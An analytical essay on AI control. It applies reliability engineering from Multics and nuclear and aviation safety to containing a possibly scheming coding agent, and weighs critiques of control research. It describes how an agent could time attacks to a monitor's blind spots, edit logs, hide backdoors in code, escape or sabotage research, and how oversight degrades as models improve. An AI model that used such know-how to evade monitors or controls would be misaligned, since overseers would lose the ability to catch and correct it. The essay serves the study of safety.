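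Honeywell's next machine moved more of the protection into hardware, but the conversion created a new flaw. The system now held two records of who could use certain privileged programs, and one of them allowed far too much access. Karger and Schell found and exploited the flaw in less than five hours of work. In September 1973 they used it to send an illegal message to the operator's console at a Honeywell plant, and Honeywell did not identify the cause until March 1974.

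Getting past the access check let Karger and Schell defeat other safeguards too. Multics kept each user's identity in protected memory and compared it with the list of people allowed to open each file. Karger and Schell could change the stored identity and pass as anyone, including the security officer, while the list of logged-in users showed nothing unusual. They could also alter records meant to reveal a break-in. The login check, file permissions and audit records all relied on the same access check, so they were not three independent layers.

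The coding company's monitor similarly depends on the agent's logs, so a restriction that reliably keeps the agent from editing those logs protects the monitor as well as the company's files. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict their surroundings, recommends that safeguards rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component doesn't defeat them all.

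Karger and Schell concluded that Multics needed rebuilding around a security kernel, a small core that would act as the reference monitor. The Air Force started this work with Honeywell, MIT and MITRE, but Air Force Systems Command ordered them to stop in August 1976. An improved Multics without the kernel received a B2 security rating in 1985, below the top rating of A1. Other teams designed a kernel to the A1 standard for VAX computers, and a kernel called GEMSOS received A1 certification. The major manufacturers largely ignored both. Karger and Schell wrote that customers were left with "several ineffective solutions collected under marketing titles like 'defense in depth'".

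Karger and Schell weren't neutral, since Karger had co-written a paper on the VAX kernel and Schell had co-written one on GEMSOS. Their history is good evidence that engineers can build a small, verified core, but weaker evidence of how many real attacks such a core would have stopped, because the mainstream products never had one.

### A reactor with two ways to shut down

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults, so the requirement was that it fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is much simpler and uses no software.

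Even if assessors knew the failure rates of both systems, they couldn't multiply them to get the chance that both fail, because a demand that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid this problem by using the probability that the simpler system contains any fault that could ever make it fail, instead of its failure rate.

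They call a system perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long people use it. It may fall short of its detailed requirements in other ways. Nobody can be certain that a system is perfect, so they describe a simple and carefully checked one as "possibly perfect". Let A be the complex system and B the simple one:

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on that demand) × P(B is imperfect)

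If A fails once in 1,000 demands, and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the two fail together on at most one demand in 100,000.

B can fail only if it is imperfect, so both systems can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so the probability that both fail on a given demand is the probability that A fails on it and B is imperfect. These two events are independent once we know their probabilities, because B either has a fault or doesn't, whichever demand arrives. If A fails today, the demand was probably hard, but this doesn't change the chance that somebody left a fault in B years ago.

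In the coding example, when 10% of harmful actions are hard to catch, two layers like the monitor together miss 8.3% of harmful actions. Suppose the company replaces the second layer with a restriction that covers all the same actions and has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The monitor still misses 10%, so the probability that a harmful action gets past both is at most 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1%. The company can calculate this limit without knowing which actions are hard to catch or how much harder they are than the others.

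### Where the 1% comes from

The probability that B is imperfect is a judgement, not a measured rate. Littlewood and Rushby would base it on a precise statement of what B must never do, a proof that B meets that statement, and tests without a single failure. They suggest values between 1% and 0.01% are credible, but admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities, so they use 1% to be cautious. If B fails even one of the final tests, the claim of perfection no longer holds, and the developers have to replace B entirely rather than correct the fault and keep claiming 1%.

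The assessors' doubts about the two systems may also be connected. If A fails in testing, they might wonder whether the developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, and that would be a reason to doubt B as well. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared problems into a separate term, C, and assume that if one exists, both systems always fail:

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

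They suggest one in 100,000 as a plausible value for C, which doubles the result to about two in 100,000. If better proofs then made B a hundred times less likely to be imperfect, the total would still be just over one in 100,000. British assessors often refuse to accept a claim below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system, however good the evidence about its parts.

### When the agent picks the moment

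A scheming agent might wait to act until the primary system is about to fail, whereas nobody chooses when a nuclear emergency happens. Littlewood and Rushby don't consider an attacker, so what follows extends their argument beyond what their paper shows.

Suppose the agent knows the gaps in A and acts only when A will fail. The probability that A fails is then 1. Leaving C aside for now, the formula becomes:

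P(attack succeeds) ≤ 1 × P(B is imperfect) = 1%

This risk is 1,000 times higher than when demands arise by chance, because A no longer helps. But the agent can't raise it above 1% by choosing better actions, since no action gets past B unless B has a fault. The three similar layers in the earlier example let such an agent through 75% of the time.

Repeated attempts make the difference larger. The table compares two layers the company might put behind its monitor, which misses 10% of harmful actions. One is an unusually good reviewer with a separate 1% chance of missing each action that gets past the monitor. The other is an access restriction with a 1% chance of containing a fault. The table leaves out the possibility that the company catches the agent and stops it.

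| Layer behind the monitor | One action at random | One action the monitor can't see | 100 actions the monitor can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who misses 1% of actions | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| Restriction with a 1% chance of a fault | at most 0.1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |

The reviewer can make a new mistake each time, while the restriction was either right or wrong before the agent started. That is a great advantage if the restriction is right, but if it is wrong, the same fault may let every copy of the agent through at every company that uses the same software. A thousand companies that relied on it would probably all be safe, but there would be a 1% chance that all were exposed at once.

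The bound also depends on the agent having no influence over the restriction. If the agent helped write the code or can alter it later, the original 1% no longer applies. This is why the 1972 panel wanted a monitor that nobody could tamper with.

The difference between a perfect B and a nearly perfect one also matters when there is an attacker. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the work to a "quasi-perfect" channel. A fault that shows up on one demand in a trillion is practically the same as no fault in a reactor, but it may not be in a computer that an agent can search for weaknesses, as Yudkowsky's googol of bad inputs shows.

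### How close this comes to a primary defence

Littlewood and Rushby's result gives a mathematical reason for Yudkowsky's advice to rely on one primary defence and treat the others as fallbacks. When the attacker can choose how to attack, the fallbacks may add nothing, and the main protection comes from the layer somebody understands. In Yudkowsky's password example, hashing corresponds to B, and the protected file is closer to A.

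The result also suggests that ordinary layers are more useful than Yudkowsky's rhetoric might imply. Against accidents, a monitor that misses 10% of actions makes the combination ten times safer, even though nobody understands the monitor. The company also doesn't need to be certain about B, since a 1% doubt is acceptable if that figure is an honest estimate.

The result helps less against errors in the designers' assumptions. These errors worry Yudkowsky most, and most of them belong in C. If the company has misunderstood what could go wrong, neither the quality of A nor a proof about B will reduce the risk. Littlewood and Rushby can give C a small value because engineers have studied reactors for decades and can state the critical requirement in a sentence. AI developers have much less reason to be confident that they have listed the ways an agent could do harm.

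A well-understood restriction would give proponents of AI control a second argument that doesn't rely on the red team. In the earlier calculation, a scheming agent had a 5.9% chance of causing a disaster, mostly because the control evaluation might be invalid. Suppose the company adds a restriction that has a 1% chance of containing a flaw. For the kinds of disaster it covers, the risk is then at most 1%, even if the evaluation is invalid. If a flaw in the restriction is independent of a mistake in the evaluation, the risk is at most about 0.06%.

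### Which AI safeguards could do this

John Rushby has since applied this way of thinking to AI with Robin Bloomfield, another specialist in critical systems. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2025), they argue that testing alone isn't enough when people need very high confidence in a system, and that engineers must also thoroughly understand how its critical components work and interact. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so a developer who accepts the argument has to build the system so that its safety doesn't depend on one.

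In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), the same two authors argue that attention tends to shift from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" as systems include more AI components, and that this is the wrong way round. A company that follows their advice would spend less effort trying to prove that its coding agent is trustworthy and more on limiting the harm it could do if it isn't.

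Aircraft guidelines already allow a similar design, in which a system that needs the highest level of assurance combines a working part built to a lower level with a monitor built to the highest. But even the lower level requires ordinary, inspectable engineering, so the guidelines aren't a precedent for putting an opaque model in the working part.

The table applies the idea to the coding company.

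| Safeguard | What people would have to establish | Could it be the well-understood layer? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's machine holds no password for the customer database | No copy of the password exists anywhere the agent can reach | Yes, for harm that needs the database |
| Isolation from the internet | No route leads out, including through shared services | Yes, if there are few connections to check |
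| A person must approve every deletion | The agent can't delete anything by another route | The rule could, but the person's judgement couldn't |
| AI monitor that looks for harmful actions | It recognises every harmful action | No |
| Human reviewer | The reviewer notices every harmful change | No |

The monitor doesn't qualify as B. The company has seen it miss 10% of harmful actions, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1, and the bound becomes P(A fails) × 1, which is no lower than the bound for A alone. The monitor can still be useful as A, but even a long run of clean tests wouldn't qualify it as B, because nobody can explain how it works.

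*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends a similar division. In one example, a sensor uses machine learning, but the guards that decide whether the system is leaving its safe limits don't. The guards need higher assurance than the sensor, and machine learning inside them might make them impossible to verify.

This doesn't entirely solve the problem, because a guard can act only on the information it has about the world. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, point out that a self-driving car gets its picture of the road from machine learning, and that nobody can assure that picture is accurate. Even a perfectly written rule against hitting pedestrians does little good if the car mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow.

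A coding agent is an easier case in one respect, because a guard that controls access to files doesn't have to recognise anything. The operating system identifies the exact file the agent is trying to open. But a guard that had to block "code that will harm customers" would need to predict how the code will behave and what customers will do with it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes building such predictions into the safety argument. Developers would supply a model of the world, a definition of safety within that model, and a verifier that calculates how well the AI system meets that definition. The paper warns that the world model's assumptions may hold only part of the time, and that people may not be able to write an accurate enough model by hand for a system that deals directly with human users or the world economy.

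The safeguards most likely to qualify as well understood are the ones that forbid whole types of action. They also tend to reduce the system's usefulness the most, and a company that opens an internet connection for each new task will eventually have too many connections to check. Even a perfect restriction prevents only the kind of harm it targets, so one that protects the database won't prevent subtle flaws in the agent's programs.

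### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research could in principle provide a different kind of well-understood layer. If researchers understood the agent well enough to show that it would never attempt a certain kind of harm, the agent itself would be possibly perfect in that respect, and the company could let it do more.

Neel Nanda, who has led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that researchers can't rule out deception by looking inside a model and finding none. Current tools capture only part of what a network computes, and the deception could be in the rest. He doesn't think studying a model's behaviour is reliable either, and he recommends using interpretability as one layer among several.

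An interpretability tool is therefore another A. The company can measure its error rate, but nobody can say that it will never miss. It could still be a particularly useful A because it uses different evidence. The monitor and the reviewer both judge what the agent does, so an action that looks innocent may get past both. A tool that reads the agent's internal activity might detect that the agent represents the action as deceptive.

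A well-understood layer might perform like the fourth layer in the earlier example, which misses 30% of hard and easy actions alike. Against an agent that always picks a hard action, it would lower the agent's success rate from 75% to about 23%. That is a large improvement, and the tool doesn't have to be nearly perfect to provide it. But 23% is still far above the 1% that a possibly perfect restriction would allow, and the agent can try again. The estimate also assumes that the tool works as well on hard actions as on easy ones. That might not be true for a scheming model, since researchers have no confirmed examples of one to test the tool on.

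### When the layer works but the rule is wrong

Critics of verification can point out that systems often fail even when a verified part works exactly as specified. Littlewood and Rushby give two examples from aviation.

In May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 went into a series of stalls. One of its monitors was specified on the assumption that the aircraft could not roll faster than 40 degrees per second, so it treated any higher reading as faulty data. The aircraft did roll faster than that, and the monitor triggered an automatic reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. Even a correct proof that the monitor met its specification would not have prevented the reset, because the false assumption was in the specification.

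The other case is an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005. The tanks that fed those engines were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one appeared healthier. The one in use had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system used its readings only if both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

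They think a simple monitor could have worked well on the A340 if it had checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, because that check would probably have raised the alarm much earlier. For the A300, they doubt that anyone could have built a good enough monitor from the information available. They also argue that such rules shouldn't be called "perfect". A rule such as the 40-degree limit only approximates what the designers care about and works better in some situations than others, so people have to measure how often it is right.

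A company that forbids its agent to send files outside could make the same kind of mistake, because information can leave a computer in other forms. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rule omits an important route. If this chance is C, the bound against an agent that chooses when to act rises from 1% to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. Reducing the chance of a fault in the code from 1% to 0.01% would lower the bound only to about 5%. The company would then do better to ask more people what the rule omits than to keep proving things about the code.

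Faulty configuration has a similar effect. In both the misconfigured tests at Anthropic and the access-check error in Multics, a safeguard differed from what its designers intended. If the company sets up 500 machines for its agent, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being left open by a mistake in its access settings, the chance that at least one is open is 39%. A proof about the access-control software doesn't cover those settings.

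These mistakes are probably more common than faults in the verified code, but they are easier to correct than the AI monitor's errors. A program can compare the access settings on all 500 machines with the intended list every hour. If somebody notices that the rule omits a route, the engineers can close that route and check that it stays closed. When the monitor misses an action, they can retrain it on that example, but they can't be sure which similar actions it will now catch, or whether it has stopped catching others.

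## How long tested safeguards stay valid as models improve

A company can close a route its restrictions missed or correct an access setting, but the agent behind those restrictions will also change. Suppose the coding company's red team has made 300 attacks without a success, which puts a ceiling of about 1% on the agent's success rate. Four months later, the company switches to a stronger new model. The monitor, the reviewer and the access restrictions stay the same, but the 1% ceiling came from testing the old agent.

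### Why the ceiling doesn't carry over

The control argument depends on the red team being at least as good as the agent at finding attacks. A red team that was much better than the old agent might be only slightly better than the new one, or worse, and the company can't tell which from the 300 clean trials. It can run the evaluation again with the new agent, but this helps only as long as the red team and the safeguards keep up with the agent.

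Tested safeguards probably won't keep up with improving models forever. Human reviewers improve little from year to year, and the AI models that a company can trust as monitors may not improve much either. Redwood Research would trust a model only if it is too weak to scheme. Unless researchers find another way to rule out scheming, a trusted monitor can't be more capable than that, while the agent it watches keeps improving. Greenblatt and Shlegeris warn of "too big of a gap between trusted labor and our most powerful AIs", where trusted labour means people and the weaker models they can rely on.

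Once the gap is too big, no safeguards a company could afford will contain the agent. The evaluations also become unreliable, so the company may not find out that its safeguards have stopped working. For systems far beyond human ability, developers would therefore need a model that doesn't scheme or, Greenblatt and Shlegeris add, a method that uses the model's inner workings.

A restriction that people understand stays valid longer. The bound for a possibly perfect restriction already assumes that the agent will exploit any flaw in it, so a stronger agent can't make that part of the bound worse. But the chance that the restriction leaves something out can grow, because a stronger agent may be able to use routes that no earlier agent could, such as persuading an employee to copy a file.

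### Guards and Houdinis

Nobody can measure the gap between a company's overseers and a model that doesn't exist yet, but Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured something similar in games. One language model plays a Guard, which tries to keep control, and another plays a Houdini, which tries to get past it. The researchers matched models of many different abilities and gave each one an Elo rating, like a chess player's, for each role. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, then:

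probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half its games, while one rated 400 points lower wins about 9%. The researchers compared models' general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

| Game | What happens | Who gained from greater general ability | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
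|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers (Guards) try to identify one hidden enemy | Both, but Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge (Guard) decides between two debaters | The judge only | 51.7%, when guessing gives 50% |
| Backdoor Code | A Houdini hides a flaw in a program and a Guard inspects it | Both, but Houdinis more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | An AI tries to escape from a fictional company | Guards, with little change for Houdinis | 9.4% |

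The last column comes from fitting straight lines to the results. It also assumes nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. For each game, Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gives the best chance of success. They estimate that success generally declines further as the gap grows.

Nested oversight fails if any step fails. Suppose skill at a game rises point for point with general ability, and the Guard has no natural advantage. Across a 400-point gap, the Guard wins 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two 200-point steps gives each step a 24% chance of success, so both succeed only 6% of the time. But if the game favours the Guard by 400 points, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58%, and four steps 52%. A chain of overseers therefore helps when overseeing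 is much easier than evading, but can otherwise reduce the chance of success.

In three of the four games, general ability helped Guards more than Houdinis, so a company that upgraded its monitor as fast as its agent might keep its oversight as effective as before, or even improve it. But a trusted monitor has to stay too weak to scheme, which limits how far the company can upgrade it.

Backdoor Code, the game closest to the coding company's problem, had the opposite result. Stronger Houdinis did better because they could more reliably write flawed programs that still passed the ordinary tests. Among the flawed programs that passed, those from stronger models were no more likely to fool the Guard.

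The percentages are poor predictors of how well a real monitor would perform, because the researchers told the models to deceive, the hidden flaws were often obvious to people, and Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect what voters like. Mafia and Backdoor Code are better evidence that a fixed overseer does worse as its opponent improves. Debate and Wargames don't show this, since stronger Houdinis did little or no better in those games than weaker ones. There is also some evidence from real products. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, although OpenAI judges Astra to be better aligned.

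### How long control might last

Engels and colleagues also propose a measure they call the control half-life. Suppose each new model brings a probability p of losing control permanently, and a new model arrives every τ months. The chance of still having control falls to one half after:

half-life = τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

If developers release a new model every four months, the half-life is about four and a half years when p is 5% and 23 years when p is 1%. The formula assumes that p stays constant, but a widening gap between models and overseers would raise it, while better safety research could lower it.

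| Risk from each new model | Time until there is an even chance of having lost control |
|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 4.5 years |
| Stays at 1% | 23 years |
| Starts at 1% and doubles each time | About 2 years |
| Starts at 1% and halves each time | Never, because the total stays just under 2% |

The last three rows begin with the same 1%. A single control evaluation can't tell a developer which of them it is in.

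Greenblatt and Shlegeris want developers to speed up safety research while control still works. In their example, safety researchers would need another 30 years to make all their previous work obsolete, AI speeds this up thirtyfold, and setting up the safeguards takes three months. The total would then be a year and three months.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris also think the period could last only six months or a year if developers advance as fast as they can. On the same figures, six months would leave three for research after the three months of preparation, enough for 7.5 of the 30 years' work. A year would leave nine months, enough for 22.5 years' work. The plan therefore depends on developers delaying the next generation of models. Greenblatt and Shlegeris consider a delay of several years plausible, partly because they expect the leading developers to be one to three years ahead of the rest.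 They see less reason to hurry towards a much stronger system, because one that sped up research 3,000-fold would finish the research in under four days but still need the three months of preparation.

### Research that looks right and isn't

The alignment researcher John Wentworth doubts that this time would help developers much. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he argues that most of the danger comes from superintelligence (systems far more capable than people), not from the earlier systems that control is meant for. He considers 2% to 20% a sensible range for the chance that an early system schemes successfully. But he thinks superintelligence would very probably kill or permanently disempower humanity unless researchers first solve some hard problems that nobody currently knows how to solve.

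If the early systems are meant to help solve those problems, their most important failure would be to produce wrong answers that look right, which Wentworth calls "slop". In his story, a safety team asks an early system how to make superintelligence safe, and it returns a convincing plan with a mistake in it. The team can't test the plan by building a superintelligence, because a failed test could be fatal. It judges the plan by how good it looks, and the developer goes ahead. The system wasn't scheming, so even a perfect detector of scheming would have found nothing.

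The team could ask the system to criticise its own plan, but the criticism might have the same weakness. The system might also flatter the researchers with clever arguments for their favourite ideas. Wentworth expects this because training rewards answers that evaluators like, and evaluators have predictable biases when the truth is hard to check. He points out that AI has done its most impressive work in areas such as mathematics and programming contests, where answers are easiest to check.

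Suppose 5% of the system's plans would work, and reviewers approve 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Only about 14% of the approved plans would work. Eliminating sabotage wouldn't change that figure if the errors were all honest mistakes.

In a comment under Wentworth's post, Shlegeris called it a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but he wasn't convinced that control should get less than about 20% of the effort spent on safety research. He thought it was clearly worthwhile to prevent early systems from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale, though he admitted that he hadn't justified a number. He also said that control includes getting useful research out of scheming models, but that researchers had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that problem was technically simpler.

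About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified the crux of their disagreement without debating it. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

In the comments, Shlegeris said that Wentworth's view seemed to require that it wouldn't matter if huge numbers of AI systems as clever as von Neumann were scheming. Wentworth replied that the critical systems might arrive before there were huge numbers of them, that they might not scheme or cooperate, or that reading their written reasoning might still be enough to catch them. The Astra results make it a little harder to rely on reading their reasoning.

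Shlegeris thought that asking a model the same question in different forms and comparing its explanations would make it much harder for the model to lie. Wentworth answered that a dangerous lie would probably be a mistake that people naturally make, so both answers could contain it. This is another common-cause failure, so agreement between the two answers is weak evidence that either is right. Shlegeris thinks researchers can mostly overcome the problem, while Wentworth claims only that it will take more than asking twice.

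Other commenters proposed an easier goal for early systems, which was to build successors at least as trustworthy as people. Those successors could then take over the work of making superintelligence safe. With this goal, developers would have to accept less unverifiable theory. But they would still have to decide whether the successors were trustworthy, and a scheming system would have a strong reason to mislead them.

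Another objection was that developers would also use controlled systems to build superintelligence sooner. If safety research and the race to superintelligence both went thirty times faster, safety researchers would be no closer to finishing in time. Shlegeris replied that this counts against almost any plan that gives developers more options, and that control isn't meant to be a complete plan. His reply is fair, but it means the value of control depends heavily on whether developers slow down.

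### Two stages of risk

One commenter illustrated Wentworth's argument with invented numbers. In the example, humanity must survive an early stage with a 10% risk of catastrophe and then a late stage with a 99% risk, so its chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9%. Spending a billion dollars on control halves the early risk to 5%, which raises that chance to 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95%. Spending the same money on making later systems safe reduces the late risk from 99% to 98%, which raises the chance to 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8%.

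The numbers support Wentworth's priorities, because late-stage work adds 0.9 percentage points and control adds only 0.05, an eighteenth as much. The commenter, however, concluded that both were worth billions of dollars and presented this as the opposite of Wentworth's conclusion.

The commenter assumed that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving whichever stage it is spent on. Doubling the odds nearly doubles the chance of survival when that chance is tiny, but adds little when it is already 90%. The table shows the effect of exactly doubling the odds at other levels of risk.

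| Early risk | Late risk | Survival now | After doubling the early odds | After doubling the late odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 99% | 0.5% | 0.67% | 0.99% |
| 10% | 50% | 45% | 47% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 81% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 10% | 45% | 60% | 47% |

The same spending does more good at the more dangerous stage. Someone who thinks the early stage is more dangerous would therefore favour control, even if they accept the rest of the calculation.

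The comparison also depends on how much it costs to reduce each risk. Even if a billion dollars reduced the late risk only from 99% to 98.94%, it would do about as much good as halving the early risk. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think control is unusually tractable because it needs no scientific breakthrough, and nobody can say the same about making superintelligence safe. But to be the better investment, control would still have to be about 18 times as cost-effective as the commenter assumed.

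The calculation also treats the two stages as separate, although the main purpose of control is to make the late stage safer. If halving the early risk also reduced the late risk to 98.1%, because controlled systems did some useful research, control would do as much good as the alternative. But if success at the early stage made developers overconfident and raised the late risk from 99% to 99.1%, the chance of survival would fall to 0.86%, lower than with no spending. Whether control is excellent, slightly useful or harmful therefore depends on changes in the late risk that are far too small for anyone to estimate.

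### The climber who is sure to fall

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safeguards can do harm by postponing a failure. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will improve her grip and help her climb higher, but it won't prevent the fall, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

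- Certain Failure: a serious safety failure will happen.
- Getting Worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- Comparison: we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safeguards than if we don't.
- Common Decency: we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, we shouldn't provide the safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle. They expect most people to want to reject the conclusion, and they ask which premise is wrong. They don't apply the argument to safeguards in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

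The argument depends mostly on Certain Failure. Suppose an AI system will fail this year without a safeguard and do 10 units of harm. With the safeguard, any failure will come later and do 100 units. If the later failure is certain, the safeguard makes the harm ten times worse. If it has a 10% chance, the expected harm is the same either way, and below 10% the safeguard reduces expected harm. If the later failure would do 1,000 units of harm, the threshold would drop to 1%. So if harm grows fast enough, a safeguard can increase expected harm even when later failure isn't certain. Cappelen and colleagues suspect that the harm from AI has no upper limit. They accept that if there is one, their argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to reach it.

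There are three arguments for doubting that safety can stay ahead of danger. The first is that every safeguard relies on fallible people or devices somewhere. The second is that each step closer to perfect safety is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. The third is that even if safety and danger grow at the same rate on average, danger will sometimes get ahead, and the later this happens, the worse the results will be.

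These are good reasons to expect a failure eventually if developers keep building stronger models and the risk from each one doesn't fall. They are weaker if the risk halves with each model, because the total then stays below 2%, or if developers stop at a level they can control. Greenblatt and Shlegeris recommend stopping at such a level and think developers could wait decades before building the most powerful systems. Cappelen and colleagues themselves list not building such systems among the replies that deserve more study.

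Getting Worse also assumes that people stop or take more care after the first failure. Falling from four feet is better than falling from forty only if the climber then gives up or climbs more carefully. If she goes straight back up, she suffers both the broken bones and the fatal fall. Cappelen and colleagues say their reasoning applies again to each new climb. But unlike a climber, who starts again from the ground, AI developers would still have their most powerful models and could continue from there.

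They discuss a related case in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first attack to succeed is then larger. They agree that in such cases the size of the first disaster is a poor guide to the total harm, though they doubt that AI disasters are as fixed as the attacks in the example. Anyone who prefers an early failure would need evidence that it would make later ones less likely or less severe.

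### Whether small accidents prevent large ones

*AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, a post from March 2025, argues that early failures might frighten society into acting, though its author calls the argument a guess about how things will turn out. The author expects control to make little difference if developers are making good progress on alignment. If they aren't, control may prevent the medium-sized accidents that would have led society to act, without preventing minor incidents or complete takeovers.

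One view is that society would probably stop most of the AI systems that control would stop, because it already has many ways to resist a takeover by any one group. On this view, the public would then see the damage, whereas if a company's safeguards stopped the attempt first, the public would probably get a vague statement that the safety systems worked as designed. In aviation, for example, people already knew about the dangers, but governments acted only after people died.

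The post also compares control to a dam that holds back small floods but not a fifty-year flood. People feel safe and build closer to the river, so the large flood does more damage. Suppose that over 50 years without the dam, the small floods would cost £10 million in total and the large one £20 million. The dam is worth having if the large flood still costs £20 million, but not if new houses push its cost above £30 million. The dam's value therefore depends on how people respond to it, and the post does not estimate how developers or governments would respond to control.

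A commenter on the post questions whether such useful accidents are likely. To support the argument, control would have to prevent the accident, and the accident would have to provoke a strong and helpful response while carrying little risk of a takeover. The commenter's best example is a weak AI that escapes and does obvious damage, with less than a 1% chance of getting much further. The commenter thinks this is improbable, because a capable schemer would be more likely to sabotage research or run unmonitored copies of itself inside the company. The public wouldn't see either of these, so there might be no warning even without control.

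The author expects something closer to a continuous range of accidents, because even clever systems will make mistakes when they try to hide. The 2026 incidents lend this view some support, since OpenAI let tests continue after several internal warnings but paused some training after the public learned of a break-in. Nobody died in that break-in, which suggests a visible failure doesn't have to kill people to change a company's behaviour. However, the pause lasted two weeks, which falls far short of the response the author hopes for.

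Another commenter objected that it seems wrong to let a medium-sized catastrophe happen because of what people might learn from it. The post's author denied wanting anyone to cause accidents on purpose. The commenter had understood that, but said the author was still arguing against preventing them. The commenter who wrote the long reply asked whether the same reasoning would favour letting anyone download extremely capable models, since that would probably cause even more visible trouble. Anyone who rejects that policy because too many people would die needs to explain why the accidents that control would prevent are different.

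Greenblatt and Shlegeris also expect a caught attempt to serve as a warning. Redwood Research counts a caught attempt as a success partly because clear evidence of scheming would make a company much more likely to shut the model down until it had a credible solution. The March 2025 post expresses doubt that a company would do this. Its concern about incentives is reasonable, because the company that catches its own model also decides how much to tell everyone else. Governments could require developers to report serious attempts, with enough evidence for outsiders to judge them. These reports would provide some of the warning of a successful attack without the damage, although a failed attack would probably alarm people less.
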